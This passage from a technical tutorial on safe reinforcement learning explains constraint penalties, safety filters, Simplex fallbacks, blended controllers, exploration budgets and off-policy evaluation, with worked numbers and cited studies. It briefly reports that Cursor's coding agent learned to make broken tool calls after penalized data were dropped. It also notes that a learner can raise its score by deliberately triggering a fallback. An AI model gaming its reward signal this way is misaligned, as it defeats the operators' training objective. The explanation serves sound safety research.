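The penalty $\kappa$ rises only after violations exceed the allowed rate, so the learner has to exceed that rate to find out how large the penalty should be. Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 1.00 and breaks the queue limit 5% of the time, a cautious one earns 0.91 and never breaks it, and the operator allows violations 1% of the time. The cautious policy is better once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.8. With $\eta = 10$, each update under the fast policy raises $\kappa$ by 0.4, so the learner runs the fast policy for five updates before it switches.

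Each update under the cautious policy then lowers $\kappa$ by 0.1. When $\kappa$ falls below 1.8, the fast policy scores higher again. If the learner always ran the higher-scoring policy, it would use the fast one in about one update out of five. Its average violation rate would be 1%, as the operator asked, but users would face a 5% rate whenever the fast policy ran. A real actor changes its policy more gradually, but it can oscillate similarly.

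A policy can behave very differently early and late in training. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) used PPO-Lagrangian to train a policy to swing a simulated pendulum upright, treating failure to reach the goal as the cost. Policies from an early, a middle and a late stage of training reached the goal in 0%, 70% and 100% of 100 trials, respectively. The final result makes the method successful if training happens in a simulator, but a live system would also have run the two earlier policies.

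Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 method mentioned earlier, tries to respect the limit at every update. It chooses the best policy within a KL divergence $\delta$ of the current one, subject to

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\big] \le d,$$

where the average is over states the old policy visits and actions the new one would take. If no nearby policy satisfies this condition, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

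The states come from the old policy, so the predicted cost can be wrong. In theory, the new policy's cost can exceed $d$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest magnitude of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C$. An $\varepsilon_C$ of 0.1 would therefore allow an excess of about 140, which is useless as a bound because the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 in this example. The bound also assumes exact cost advantages, but a cost critic may have very few violations to learn from.

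Both methods limit an average, which can stay low even when a severe failure occurs. A 1% limit over a 30-day month allows 7.2 hours of violations, which could all occur in a single outage.

### Checking each action

A filter checks every action before it takes effect. In *shielding*, which is one kind of filter, engineers write a safety rule and use a model of the system to work out which actions could break it. When the policy proposes one of those actions, the shield blocks or replaces it. For the load balancer, a simple shield could block new requests to any server whose queue already holds 100, but the policy would have no permitted action if all ten servers reached that limit.

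A *control barrier function* acts earlier by limiting how fast the system can approach the boundary. It assigns each state a margin $h(s)$, which is zero at the boundary and positive inside it, and allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t).$$

Let $h$ be 100 minus the longest queue, with $\alpha = 0.2$. At a queue of 80, the margin $h$ is 20 and must be at least 16 after the next step, so the queue can grow to 84. At 95, it can grow only to 96. If a proposed action breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the rule. To check an action, the filter needs a model that predicts the next state. If the model predicts one new request and ten arrive, the filter may approve an action that breaks the limit.

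*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024) adds a filter of this general kind to a PPO learner. In a simulated company network connecting a headquarters and three branches, the learner split traffic between a private line and the internet. The filter checks capacity directly instead of limiting how fast the margin shrinks. If a proposed split would overload a link, the filter searches up to 20,000 similar splits and uses the closest one that fits.

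Plain PPO overloaded links early in training, and the network had to reject traffic. With the best of three search rules, PPO caused no capacity violations during training and ended with nearly optimal delays. But the search is a heuristic and can miss a safe traffic split. If it finds none, it uses the least overloaded split it has tried, so the "hard" safety depends on the search succeeding, as it did in simulation.

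Filters also create a problem for the training data, similar to the one in OnRL when other software changed the learner's bitrates. Suppose the policy chooses server A 90% of the time and server B 10%, and the filter always replaces A with B. If the system stores the corrected action, as Dinh and colleagues do, the log will contain only B. An error in the critic's estimate for a state normally cancels out across actions, but here it can't. If the estimate is too high, B looks worse than expected every time, and the learner shifts towards A, which the filter has to block.

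If the log records the proposed action instead, A and B lead to identical results, so the critic can't learn that A is worse. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ambiguity as a reason that filtered learners improve slowly.

### Switching to a fallback policy

The *Simplex* design, which comes from control engineering, hands over control completely. Engineers start with a fallback controller and prove, from a model of the system, that it keeps the system safe from any state within a certain region. A monitor measures the margin to the edge of that region, often as

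$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s,$$

where the matrix $P$ sets the shape of the region. The learner acts while $\Delta$ is above a threshold, and the fallback acts otherwise. Suppose only a cart's position $x$ mattered and the safe region extended 1 metre either side of the centre. Then $\Delta = 1 - x^2$, and a threshold of 0.36 would switch control at 80 centimetres. The last 20 centimetres leave the fallback room to stop the cart.

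*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to a load balancer with ten servers. When the longest queue exceeds 100 requests, a simple rule takes over and sends each request to the shortest queue. The rule can be suboptimal as long as it eventually drains the queues, which it does if the servers together can keep up with demand.

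They tested the design in a simulation with three sudden changes: a different mix of request sizes, twice as many requests, and a reshuffling of the servers' speeds. Each time, the learner's current policy soon pushed a queue past 100, and the fallback drained it while the learner adapted. Queues stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds, whereas a learner without the fallback made the system collapse. The limit of 100 triggered the fallback but did not cap the queues, so the operator had to set it low enough to leave time for recovery.

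Mao and colleagues also proved that if the best policy never enters the unsafe states, excluding those states doesn't change which policy is best. But if the best policy sometimes lets a queue reach 120 during a burst, this learner can't find it.

The design also needs a fallback that engineers can trust. Mao and colleagues note that self-driving vehicles have no guaranteed-safe fallback, unlike many problems in computer systems. The code editor can easily fall back to showing nothing.

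### How the switch changes the data

The table shows five decisions around a switch. Suppose each decision covers 0.01 seconds, 400 requests are unfinished throughout, and the reward for each decision is minus its duration multiplied by the number of unfinished requests. A penalty of $\beta = 500$ per second applies while the fallback is in control.

| Decision | Longest queue | In control | Server chosen | Policy's probability for that server | Reward |
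|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Learner | 4 | 0.30 | −4 |
| 2 | 100 | Learner | 4 | 0.30 | −4 |
| 3 | 101 | Fallback | 7 | 0.05 | −9 |
| 4 | 101 | Fallback | 2 | 0.10 | −9 |
| 5 | 100 | Learner | 6 | 0.15 | −4 |

The actor shouldn't train on decisions 3 and 4, because the fallback would have made them regardless of the policy's parameters. As Mao and colleagues point out, an on-policy learner has to omit these decisions to avoid bias, and it can lose a lot of its training data when the fallback acts often.

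Deleting the two rows would also delete the penalty, so decision 2, which caused the switch, would look no worse than decision 1. Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls after a similar deletion. The solution is to treat the whole episode of fallback control as a consequence of decision 2. Ignoring discounting, the reward for decision 2 becomes $-4 - 9 - 9 = -22$, and its next state is the one at decision 5.

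The critic can still train on the fallback's rows if it is meant to estimate the value of the combined system. But the data contain nothing about what the learner would do when the queue is above 100. If the operator later raised the limit to 150, the learner would take control in states where it had never acted.

### Why triggering the fallback needs a penalty

At the start of training, the fallback is better at the task than the learner, so a learner can improve its score by getting the fallback to take over. Mao and colleagues therefore minimize

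$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,M_i + \beta \sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fallback active}],$$

where $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests between decisions. The average cost per second is then the average number of unfinished requests plus $\beta$ times the share of time in fallback. With invented numbers:

| Policy | Unfinished requests | Time in fallback | Cost, $\beta = 0$ | Cost, $\beta = 100$ | Cost, $\beta = 500$ |
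|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, picks servers at random | 300 | 10% | 300 | 310 | 350 |
| Keeps overloading one server | 150 | 60% | 150 | 210 | 450 |
| Well trained | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The well-trained policy is best at every penalty, but the learner starts from a random policy and has to reach it in small steps. Without a penalty, overloading one server halves the random policy's cost, and the learner can get stuck doing that. A penalty of 100 is still too small to prevent this, because the overloading and random policies have equal cost at $\beta = 300$. This is the reverse of the maze experiment described earlier, where a reward for falling back led the policy to stop attempting the maze.

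The learner also needs to explore when conditions change. Mao and colleagues increase the entropy bonus if the fallback triggers repeatedly after a long stable period, then slowly reduce it. They acknowledge that exploration can itself trigger the fallback, and that their hand-set rules are unlikely to work in other applications.

### Blending the two policies

Cao and colleagues argue that abrupt switching damages the critic as well as the actor's data. Their method, AutoSafe, runs a weighted average of the learner's action and the safe controller's:

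$$\tilde a = (1-b)\,a_{\text{learner}} + b\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad b = \frac{e^{\,p(1-\tilde\Delta)} - 1}{e^{\,p} - 1}$$

The margin $\tilde\Delta$ is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. The safe controller's action is blended with the learner's using weight $b$, and a larger $p$ makes the safe controller take over later. Halfway to the edge, $b$ is 0.38 for $p = 1$ and 0.08 for $p = 5$. If the learner outputs a force of 10 on a cart and the safe controller outputs −6, the blended force at that point is about 4 for $p = 1$. Blending also multiplies the learner's random variation by $1-b$, so the learner explores less as danger increases.

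Because the blend changes smoothly, the gradient can pass through it, so the learner's updates reflect how its own action affected the result. The learner also adjusts $p$ to increase its reward. This adjustment would be risky on its own, but the safe controller always takes over completely at the edge.

Cao and colleagues combined AutoSafe with soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared it with other methods on simulated tasks, including controlling insulin and flying a quadrotor. The table gives average safety violations over five runs.

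| Method | Cart-pole | Insulin | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with no safety method | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Control barrier function | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex switching | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method had more violations than unconstrained SAC on three of the four tasks, so a constraint in the objective can fail to make training safer. Simplex was nearly as safe as AutoSafe, but its average return on the quadrotor was 17.5, compared with 741 for AutoSafe. Simplex had a slightly better return on insulin control. AutoSafe's designers ran all the baselines themselves, and better tuning might have helped some of them.

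Another experiment isolates the effect of abrupt switching. The safe controller held a cart at the centre of its track, while the learner's target was 0, 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. With the two more distant targets, the switching learner's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and its critic's error rose sharply. The blended learner kept improving. Learners may therefore have the most trouble when the safe controller's goal conflicts with their own.

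AutoSafe also trained a policy on a physical cart-pole. A small computer ran the policy 50 times a second and received updates from a workstation. Over three runs, the learner improved safely while relying less on the safe controller. This is direct evidence of safe live learning, but on a simple machine with well-understood physics. The method needs a model good enough to design the safe controller, and it needs actions that can be averaged. A traffic split can be averaged, but a choice between two servers, or between showing a suggestion and showing nothing, can't.

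### Predicting danger on a real robot

Where no good model exists, a system can learn when to intervene. One signal it can use is uncertainty. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed defaulting to a safer policy when a learned one leaves its "comfort zone". In tests on Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, the choice of uncertainty signal strongly affected performance.

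In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) combine uncertainty with predicted risk. Their safety critic estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation, and how much evidence supports that estimate. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. They trained the recovery policy beforehand on human demonstrations and set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

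They tested the method on a robot arm that had to insert a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching parts of a motherboard. Each version trained in three separate three-hour sessions:

| Version | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary safety critic, same recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty trigger | 32 | 66% |
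| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary safety critic came from the uncertainty trigger. SEVI still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu say it offers no formal guarantee. In a separate test with distracting objects and different cable layouts, the safety critic caught 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions. This is a serious weakness in a live system, where a filter is needed mainly for unfamiliar conditions.

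SEVI doesn't penalize the learner for triggering recovery, but interventions still became less frequent in the training run that Shithil and Liu plot. The recovery policy moves the robot to safety but doesn't insert the connector, so triggering it probably just delays the reward. A penalty matters more when the fallback performs the learner's task, as it does in the load balancer. SEVI's learner is also off-policy, so it can train on the recovery policy's actions.

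### A guarantee for a policy that has stopped learning

The CALF wrapper chooses between a trained policy and a fallback that provably reaches a goal. It stores the highest critic estimate it has accepted. If the current estimate exceeds the stored one by at least $\nu$, the trained policy acts and the new estimate replaces the old one. Otherwise, the trained policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts in the remaining cases.

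*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the wrapper inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal. The critic's estimates have an upper limit, so the record can rise by $\nu$ only finitely many times. The extra turns also run out because their probabilities have a finite sum, so after some point only the fallback acts.

That point may come too late to be useful. If the critic's estimate starts at −300 and can't exceed 0, a margin of 0.0155 allows more than 19,000 increases, but the pendulum task lasts only 200 steps. In experiments by Malaniya and colleagues, the wrapper reached the goal in only 12% of trials when it was set to rely heavily on a poorly trained policy. With a well-trained policy and a more cautious setting, it reached the goal every time and had a better average return than either policy alone. The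 fallback policy chose about 85% of the actions.

Malaniya and colleagues designed the wrapper to reach a goal, not to prevent violations on the way. The wrapper also keeps the policy, critic and fallback fixed during use, so these results don't show that live learning can be safe. The proof suggests that live learning is hard because, in a service that ran without resets, the learner would eventually lose control for good and stop collecting data on its own actions. An earlier algorithm called CALF learns while it runs, but it has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every step.

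### Exploration budgets

An operator can also accept some bad trials and limit their total cost. *Conservative bandits* are one-step learners that must keep their cumulative reward close to that of a known baseline. If the baseline earns $\mu_0$ per decision on average, the learner must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

usually in expectation and with high probability. Before each trial, it adds up a cautious estimate of what it has earned so far and the least it could plausibly earn from the new action. If the total would still meet the requirement, it runs the trial. If not, it uses the baseline and builds up more slack.

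Suppose the shortest-queue rule answers 90% of requests on time, and the operator will give up 1% of that. The requirement is then 0.891 on-time answers per request. After 100,000 requests under the baseline, the learner has a slack of 900 on-time answers above the requirement. With no data on the new action, it must allow for every trial failing, so each trial uses 0.891 of the slack, which covers about 1,000 trials. Once the data show that the new action succeeds at least 85% of the time, the learner can explore faster, because each trial uses only 0.041 and the same slack would cover almost 22,000.

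The budget doesn't control when the harm occurs or who suffers it. After a billion requests under the baseline, the rule would allow about 10 million failures in a row, perhaps all in one region on one afternoon. Like other bandits, the learner also ignores delayed effects, so in the load balancer it would attribute the harm from a longer queue to whichever actions came next. A budget also can't account for harm that no later reward can offset, such as a damaged machine.

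The learner also needs a current estimate of the baseline's performance. If traffic doubles, the shortest-queue rule might answer only 70% of requests on time, and a learner still using the earlier 90% figure would stop exploring just when a new policy was needed. Underestimating the baseline is more dangerous because it lets the learner run more harmful trials than the operator intended. High-confidence policy improvement applies similar cautious estimates to logged data before the new policy is deployed.

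## Offline evaluation from logged data

Filters and exploration budgets limit the harm from a bad policy once it is acting. Analysts can use off-policy evaluation to reject some bad policies before that point, based on decisions the service has already made. The old policy made those decisions, so analysts have to correct for the difference between it and the new policy.

### Importance sampling for one decision

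Suppose the code editor's current policy shows a suggestion inside comments 20% of the time, and a retrained policy would do so 60% of the time. The log contains five decisions by the current policy:

| Decision | Action | Probability, current policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show; accepted | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Show nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
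| 3 | Show nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Show; rejected | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 5 | Show nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The new policy is three times as likely to show a suggestion, so each suggestion in the log counts three times. *Importance sampling* averages the weighted rewards, which gives $1.5/5 = 0.30$. To see why this works, let $b$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the new one. An action appears in the log with probability $b(a \mid s)$, and the weight cancels that probability:

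$$\sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\,r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the new policy's expected reward. The cancellation requires $b$ to be positive for every action the new policy might take.

The estimate is right on average over many logs, but the estimate from any one log can be far off. If programmers accept half of the suggestions in comments, showing one is worth 0.25 and the new policy's true value is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The estimate is twice that because this log happens to contain two suggestions, while the current policy would show an average of one in five.

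*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions, which gives $1.5/7.5 = 0.20$. This corrects for the weights averaging 1.5 here when they should average 1. It adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows, but it keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards. If programmers had accepted both suggestions, the ordinary estimate would have been 0.90, although the maximum reward per decision is 0.75.

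A related method subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. The weights average 1 in the long run, so a constant chosen in advance causes no bias. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that minimizes the variance. In simulated recommendation tasks, using this constant gave lower errors than weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust method described next.

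### Adding a model of the reward

An analyst could instead fit a model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward for each action, then average its predictions over the new policy's choices. Suppose a model trained on other data predicts a reward of 0.20 for showing a suggestion in a comment and 0 for showing nothing. If the new policy shows a suggestion with probability 0.6, its estimated average reward is $0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.12$. This estimate has little random error, but if the model is wrong, more data of the same kind may not correct the estimate.

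The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's estimate and uses the weights to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

In the table, the accepted suggestion adds $3 \times (0.75 - 0.20) = 1.65$ and the rejected one adds $3 \times (-0.25 - 0.20) = -1.35$. The average correction is 0.06, so the estimate is 0.18. The correction removes the model's bias on average if the logged probabilities are right, and it averages zero if the model is right, even when the probabilities are wrong. The estimator therefore needs only the probabilities or the model to be right, but it can fail badly when both are wrong.

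### Evaluating a whole session

For a sequence of decisions, the analyst compares the probability of the whole session under each policy. Each of these probabilities is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Given the same history and action, the environment's responses have the same probabilities under both policies. These probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the analyst doesn't need a model of how programmers behave. The session's weight is the product of the weights for its decisions, $w_{1:T} = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T$. Ordinary importance sampling averages $w_{1:T}\,G$ over the logged sessions, where $G$ is a session's return.

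A suggestion at step 8 can't change whether the programmer accepted one at step 2. *Per-decision importance sampling* therefore multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step:

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, w_{1:t}\, r_t.$$

This estimate is also unbiased and usually less noisy, because early rewards are not multiplied by the weights from later steps. Rewards near the end of the session are still multiplied by almost the full product of weights.

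### Why long sessions use up the log

Suppose the logging policy chose each of two actions half the time, and the new policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Their average under the logging policy is 1, but their mean square is $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$. Over $T$ independent decisions, the product of the weights has a mean square of $1.64^T$.

A rough *effective sample size* is the number of logged sessions divided by the mean squared weight. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes it as the number of samples from the current policy that would be as useful as the weighted ones.

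| Decisions per session | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a million logged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610,000 |
| 10 | 141 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 50 | 55 billion | Less than one |

When sessions have 50 decisions, the log almost certainly contains none that are typical of the new policy. The new policy would take its preferred action at least 45 times in about 62% of sessions, while the logged policy would do so in about two sessions per billion. The estimate will usually be close to zero, and it may look precise, because the log lacks the sessions with huge weights that would reveal the problem.

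In per-decision importance sampling, the variance from a reward at step $t$ scales roughly as $(1.64\gamma^2)^t$, so it shrinks with $t$ only under severe discounting, when $\gamma$ is below 0.78.

Small policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chose the two actions 55% and 45% of the time, the mean squared weight over 50 decisions would be only 1.64, and the million sessions would be worth about 608,000. This favours services that update often and in small steps. But a small change usually makes a small difference to performance, so the operator needs a more precise estimate to tell whether it helped.

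### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying weights by learning the new policy's action values from logged transitions. For each transition, it computes the target

$$y = r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

fits $Q$ to these targets, recomputes them and repeats. It works like the off-policy critics described earlier, except that the policy stays fixed. It also doesn't need the logged probabilities.

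The method has low variance, but its estimates can be badly wrong where data are sparse. They can also diverge, because the method has all three parts of the deadly triad. A small training error is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because if every estimate is too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels between the estimate and its target. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1.00 everywhere leaves a gap of only 0.01.

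The doubly robust method also extends to sequences. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the model's average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions. Working backward from the end of the session, the analyst computes

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + w_t\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The weights now multiply only the model's errors. If those errors are about a fifth as large as the returns, the variance falls by a factor of about 25. In the 90/10 example, the factor of 141 at ten decisions would fall to about 6, but at 50 decisions the factor would still be more than two billion.

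| Method | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | None, if the probabilities are right and the log covers the new policy's actions | Can grow exponentially with session length |
| Per-decision | None, under the same conditions | Usually lower, especially for early rewards |
| Weighted | Small, and shrinks as the log grows | Usually much lower, but long sessions remain a problem |
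| Fitted Q evaluation | Can be large and persist with more data | Usually low |
| Doubly robust | None if either the probabilities or the model is right | Low with a good model, otherwise similar to importance sampling |

### YouTube's corrected recommender

An early large-scale use of importance weights in a live service was to train a policy rather than evaluate one. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that chose among millions of videos. It learned from the logs of several recommenders, and its engineers updated its parameters many times before deploying each new version.

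In the paper's simulation, ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the behaviour policy favoured the worst ones. According to the paper's formula, a learner without importance weights would end up choosing the best item only 4.5% of the time, because the log contains few examples of it. With the weights, the learner converged on always choosing the best item.

The production system used an approximation. Full session weights were too noisy, so Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the action they were updating. They also capped it:

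$$\bar w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)},\ c\right).$$

A lower cap on the weights reduces noise but adds bias. The production cap was $e^3$, or about 20. In a live experiment, raising it to $e^5$, or about 148, reduced the time users spent watching videos by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the looser cap could let the policy overfit to a few logged actions that happened to earn high rewards. The result shows that noisy weights can harm a live service, but it does not show that capped weights give accurate evaluations.

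In other live tests, adding the basic correction raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but didn't significantly change watching time. A further version, which accounted for the system recommending several videos at once, raised watching time by 0.85%. All of these figures come from YouTube's own experiments.

Researchers have since tried to restore some of the weights that YouTube dropped. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies weights over several steps, using an estimate of the behaviour policy. This accounts for more of the session but brings back some of the variance.

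### From an estimate to a decision

An operator needs to know whether a new policy is likely to be worse than the current one, and a single estimate of the new policy's value can't show that. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*, which uses importance-weighted returns to compute a lower bound on that value.

The main obstacle is that standard bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, depend on the largest possible weighted return. In the ten-decision example, a session's weight can reach $1.8^{10} \approx 357$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and every logged session earned 0.5. With a million sessions, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence subtracts 0.44 from the estimate, leaving a lower bound of only 0.06.

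Capping large values can raise the guaranteed lower bound. When returns can't be negative, a cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With weights capped at 40, the average falls to about 0.35, but the bound subtracts only 0.05, so the guarantee rises to about 0.30. Thomas and colleagues used a tighter inequality that builds on this idea. A normal approximation would give a lower bound of 0.49, but that bound isn't guaranteed and can be badly wrong when a few huge weights dominate the average.

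*High-confidence policy improvement* turns this bound into a deployment rule. The operator splits the log in two, uses one part to find a promising policy, and uses the other to compute the lower bound on that policy's performance. The operator deploys the new policy if the bound exceeds the current policy's performance, and otherwise keeps the current one. If the bound's assumptions hold, the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most a chosen $\delta$, such as 5%.

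That limit applies to each test. A service that tests 12 policies a day at $\delta = 0.05$ could accept an average of up to 219 worse policies a year. To keep the chance of any mistake in a year below 5%, the operator could divide $\delta$ by the 4,380 tests. With Hoeffding's inequality, this only about doubles the margin, which scales with $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. Repeated testing is therefore practical if every test has enough fresh data.

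*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published in 2019, restricts the new policy instead of testing it afterwards. Here "bootstrapping" means falling back on the old policy, not updating one estimate from another. If the log has too few examples of an action in a given state, the new policy must give that action the same probability there as the old policy did. The learner can redistribute only the remaining probability among the other actions.

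For example, suppose the code editor can show three lengths of suggestion, and the operator requires at least 50 examples:

| Length | Examples | Old probability | Estimated reward | Unrestricted policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Long | 10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.05 |

The unrestricted learner relies entirely on ten examples. SPIBB keeps trying long suggestions at the old rate, so the next log will contain more evidence about them, but it would also keep taking a rare harmful action at the old rate. A variant of SPIBB lets the learner reduce the probability of actions with few observations but not increase it.

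SPIBB guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. This guarantee can require far more examples per action than a practical log contains, so operators often have to choose the minimum number by experiment.

### Risk control over repeated deployments

Bounds that treat logged records as independent may be wrong in live learning, because earlier records shape the policies that produce later ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for repeated deployments.

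Before each deployment, the method starts with a fixed set of candidate policies, such as more and less cautious versions of the latest update. A candidate's *risk* is its expected loss, for example its rate of harmful errors. The operator sets a limit $\alpha$ on the risk and an allowed failure probability $\delta$.

Guo and colleagues estimate a candidate policy's risk from past losses. They weight each loss by the probability that its record came last, given the set of records but not their order. The exact calculation sums over every possible order, which is infeasible for all but small logs. They approximate it by building a matrix of the probability each policy gives to each recorded action, then rescaling the rows and columns until each sums to one. They use the last row as the weights. They also add a hypothetical next record with the worst possible loss. If one fixed policy had produced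 the whole log, the exact weights would be the same as in weighted importance sampling.

The method then adds a safety margin. To set it, the method multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number, finds the largest resulting error across all candidates, and repeats this many times to estimate how large such errors tend to be. Suppose $\alpha = 0.10$, the margin is 0.025, and three candidates have estimated risks of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. With the margin added, the totals are 0.075, 0.095 and 0.115, so the first two candidates pass and the third fails. If no candidate passes, the operator deploys a fallback policy.

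An earlier method, conformal policy control, gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the expected risk. An expected risk of 4% could mean zero risk in nine deployments out of ten and 40% in the tenth. Guo and colleagues prove that the probability of exceeding the risk limit in a given round is at most $\delta$, but only asymptotically, as the amount of data grows without bound. Their guarantee covers each round separately, not the whole series of deployments.

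The proof needs several conditions:

- Each decision is a one-step problem, and the mix of situations doesn't change.
- The distribution of losses for a given situation and action stays the same.
- The log records each policy's probabilities, and every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.
- The deployed policies gradually settle down.
- The set of candidates is finite and fixed, and the operator has a fallback known to satisfy the limit.

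These conditions exclude many of the cases where live learning is attractive. An operator who keeps updating a policy because users change can't assume that situations and losses stay fixed. The result also doesn't cover an actor-critic learner whose actions change later states.

Only two of the four experiments involved feedback from deployment. In one, a policy classified breast tumours, with a 4% limit on missed cancers. It started with 50 examples and received 20 more each round. In the other, a policy picked one of six stocks, with a 10% limit on picking the worst. Over 500 runs of each experiment, the method met its targets. It earned less reward than the baselines on the tumour task, partly because it was more cautious. Both experiments used stored datasets, so no patients or investors were at risk.

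A third experiment shows how old data can distort a test's results. It replayed 11 saved versions of a small language model that answered safety questions or declined to answer. *Learn-then-Test*, an established method that assumes independent data from an unchanging source, stayed within the 10% error limit when it began with 512 or 1,024 records from the initial model, but exceeded it in later rounds when it began with 4,096. The extra records gave the test stronger evidence about a model that was no longer in use. Guo and colleagues' method stayed within the limit in all three cases. The fourth experiment filtered claims in medical answers and involved no policy changes.

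### Actions missing from the log

An estimator can evaluate an action missing from the log only by assuming that it resembles logged actions. This limitation affects the code editor more than the two-action example suggests, because retraining the model changes the text of suggestions as well as how often they appear. Programmers' reactions to the old text may be weak evidence of how they will react to the new text, even though both actions are logged as "show".

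London's *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* examines a similar problem at Amazon. In a two-stage recommender, one model picks a set of candidates and another ranks them. Replacing the first model creates a new set of possible actions. Engineers have traditionally judged candidate-picking models with standard retrieval metrics on curated data, but these metrics don't always reflect the models' effect on users.

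Exploration can make logged data more useful for later evaluation. If the current policy gives every available action a probability of at least 5%, no one-step weight can exceed 20. But the operator has to accept any loss in performance from this exploration before knowing which policies will need testing.

### Missing probabilities and hidden causes

YouTube's engineers had to estimate action probabilities because they didn't control all the recommenders, and some always made the same choice in a given situation. A second output of their network predicted how often the mixture of recommenders chose each video. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) similarly estimates how a tutoring system assigned exercises of different difficulty.

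These estimates can be unreliable even when few weights are extreme. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded a cap of 50, but the predicted probabilities for the coach's choice of tool differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. The paper evaluates each turn separately rather than measuring a policy's long-term value. Such errors could multiply over a longer sequence of turns.

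A more serious problem arises when something outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose programmers can choose between two coding models, and the larger one is better on every kind of request:

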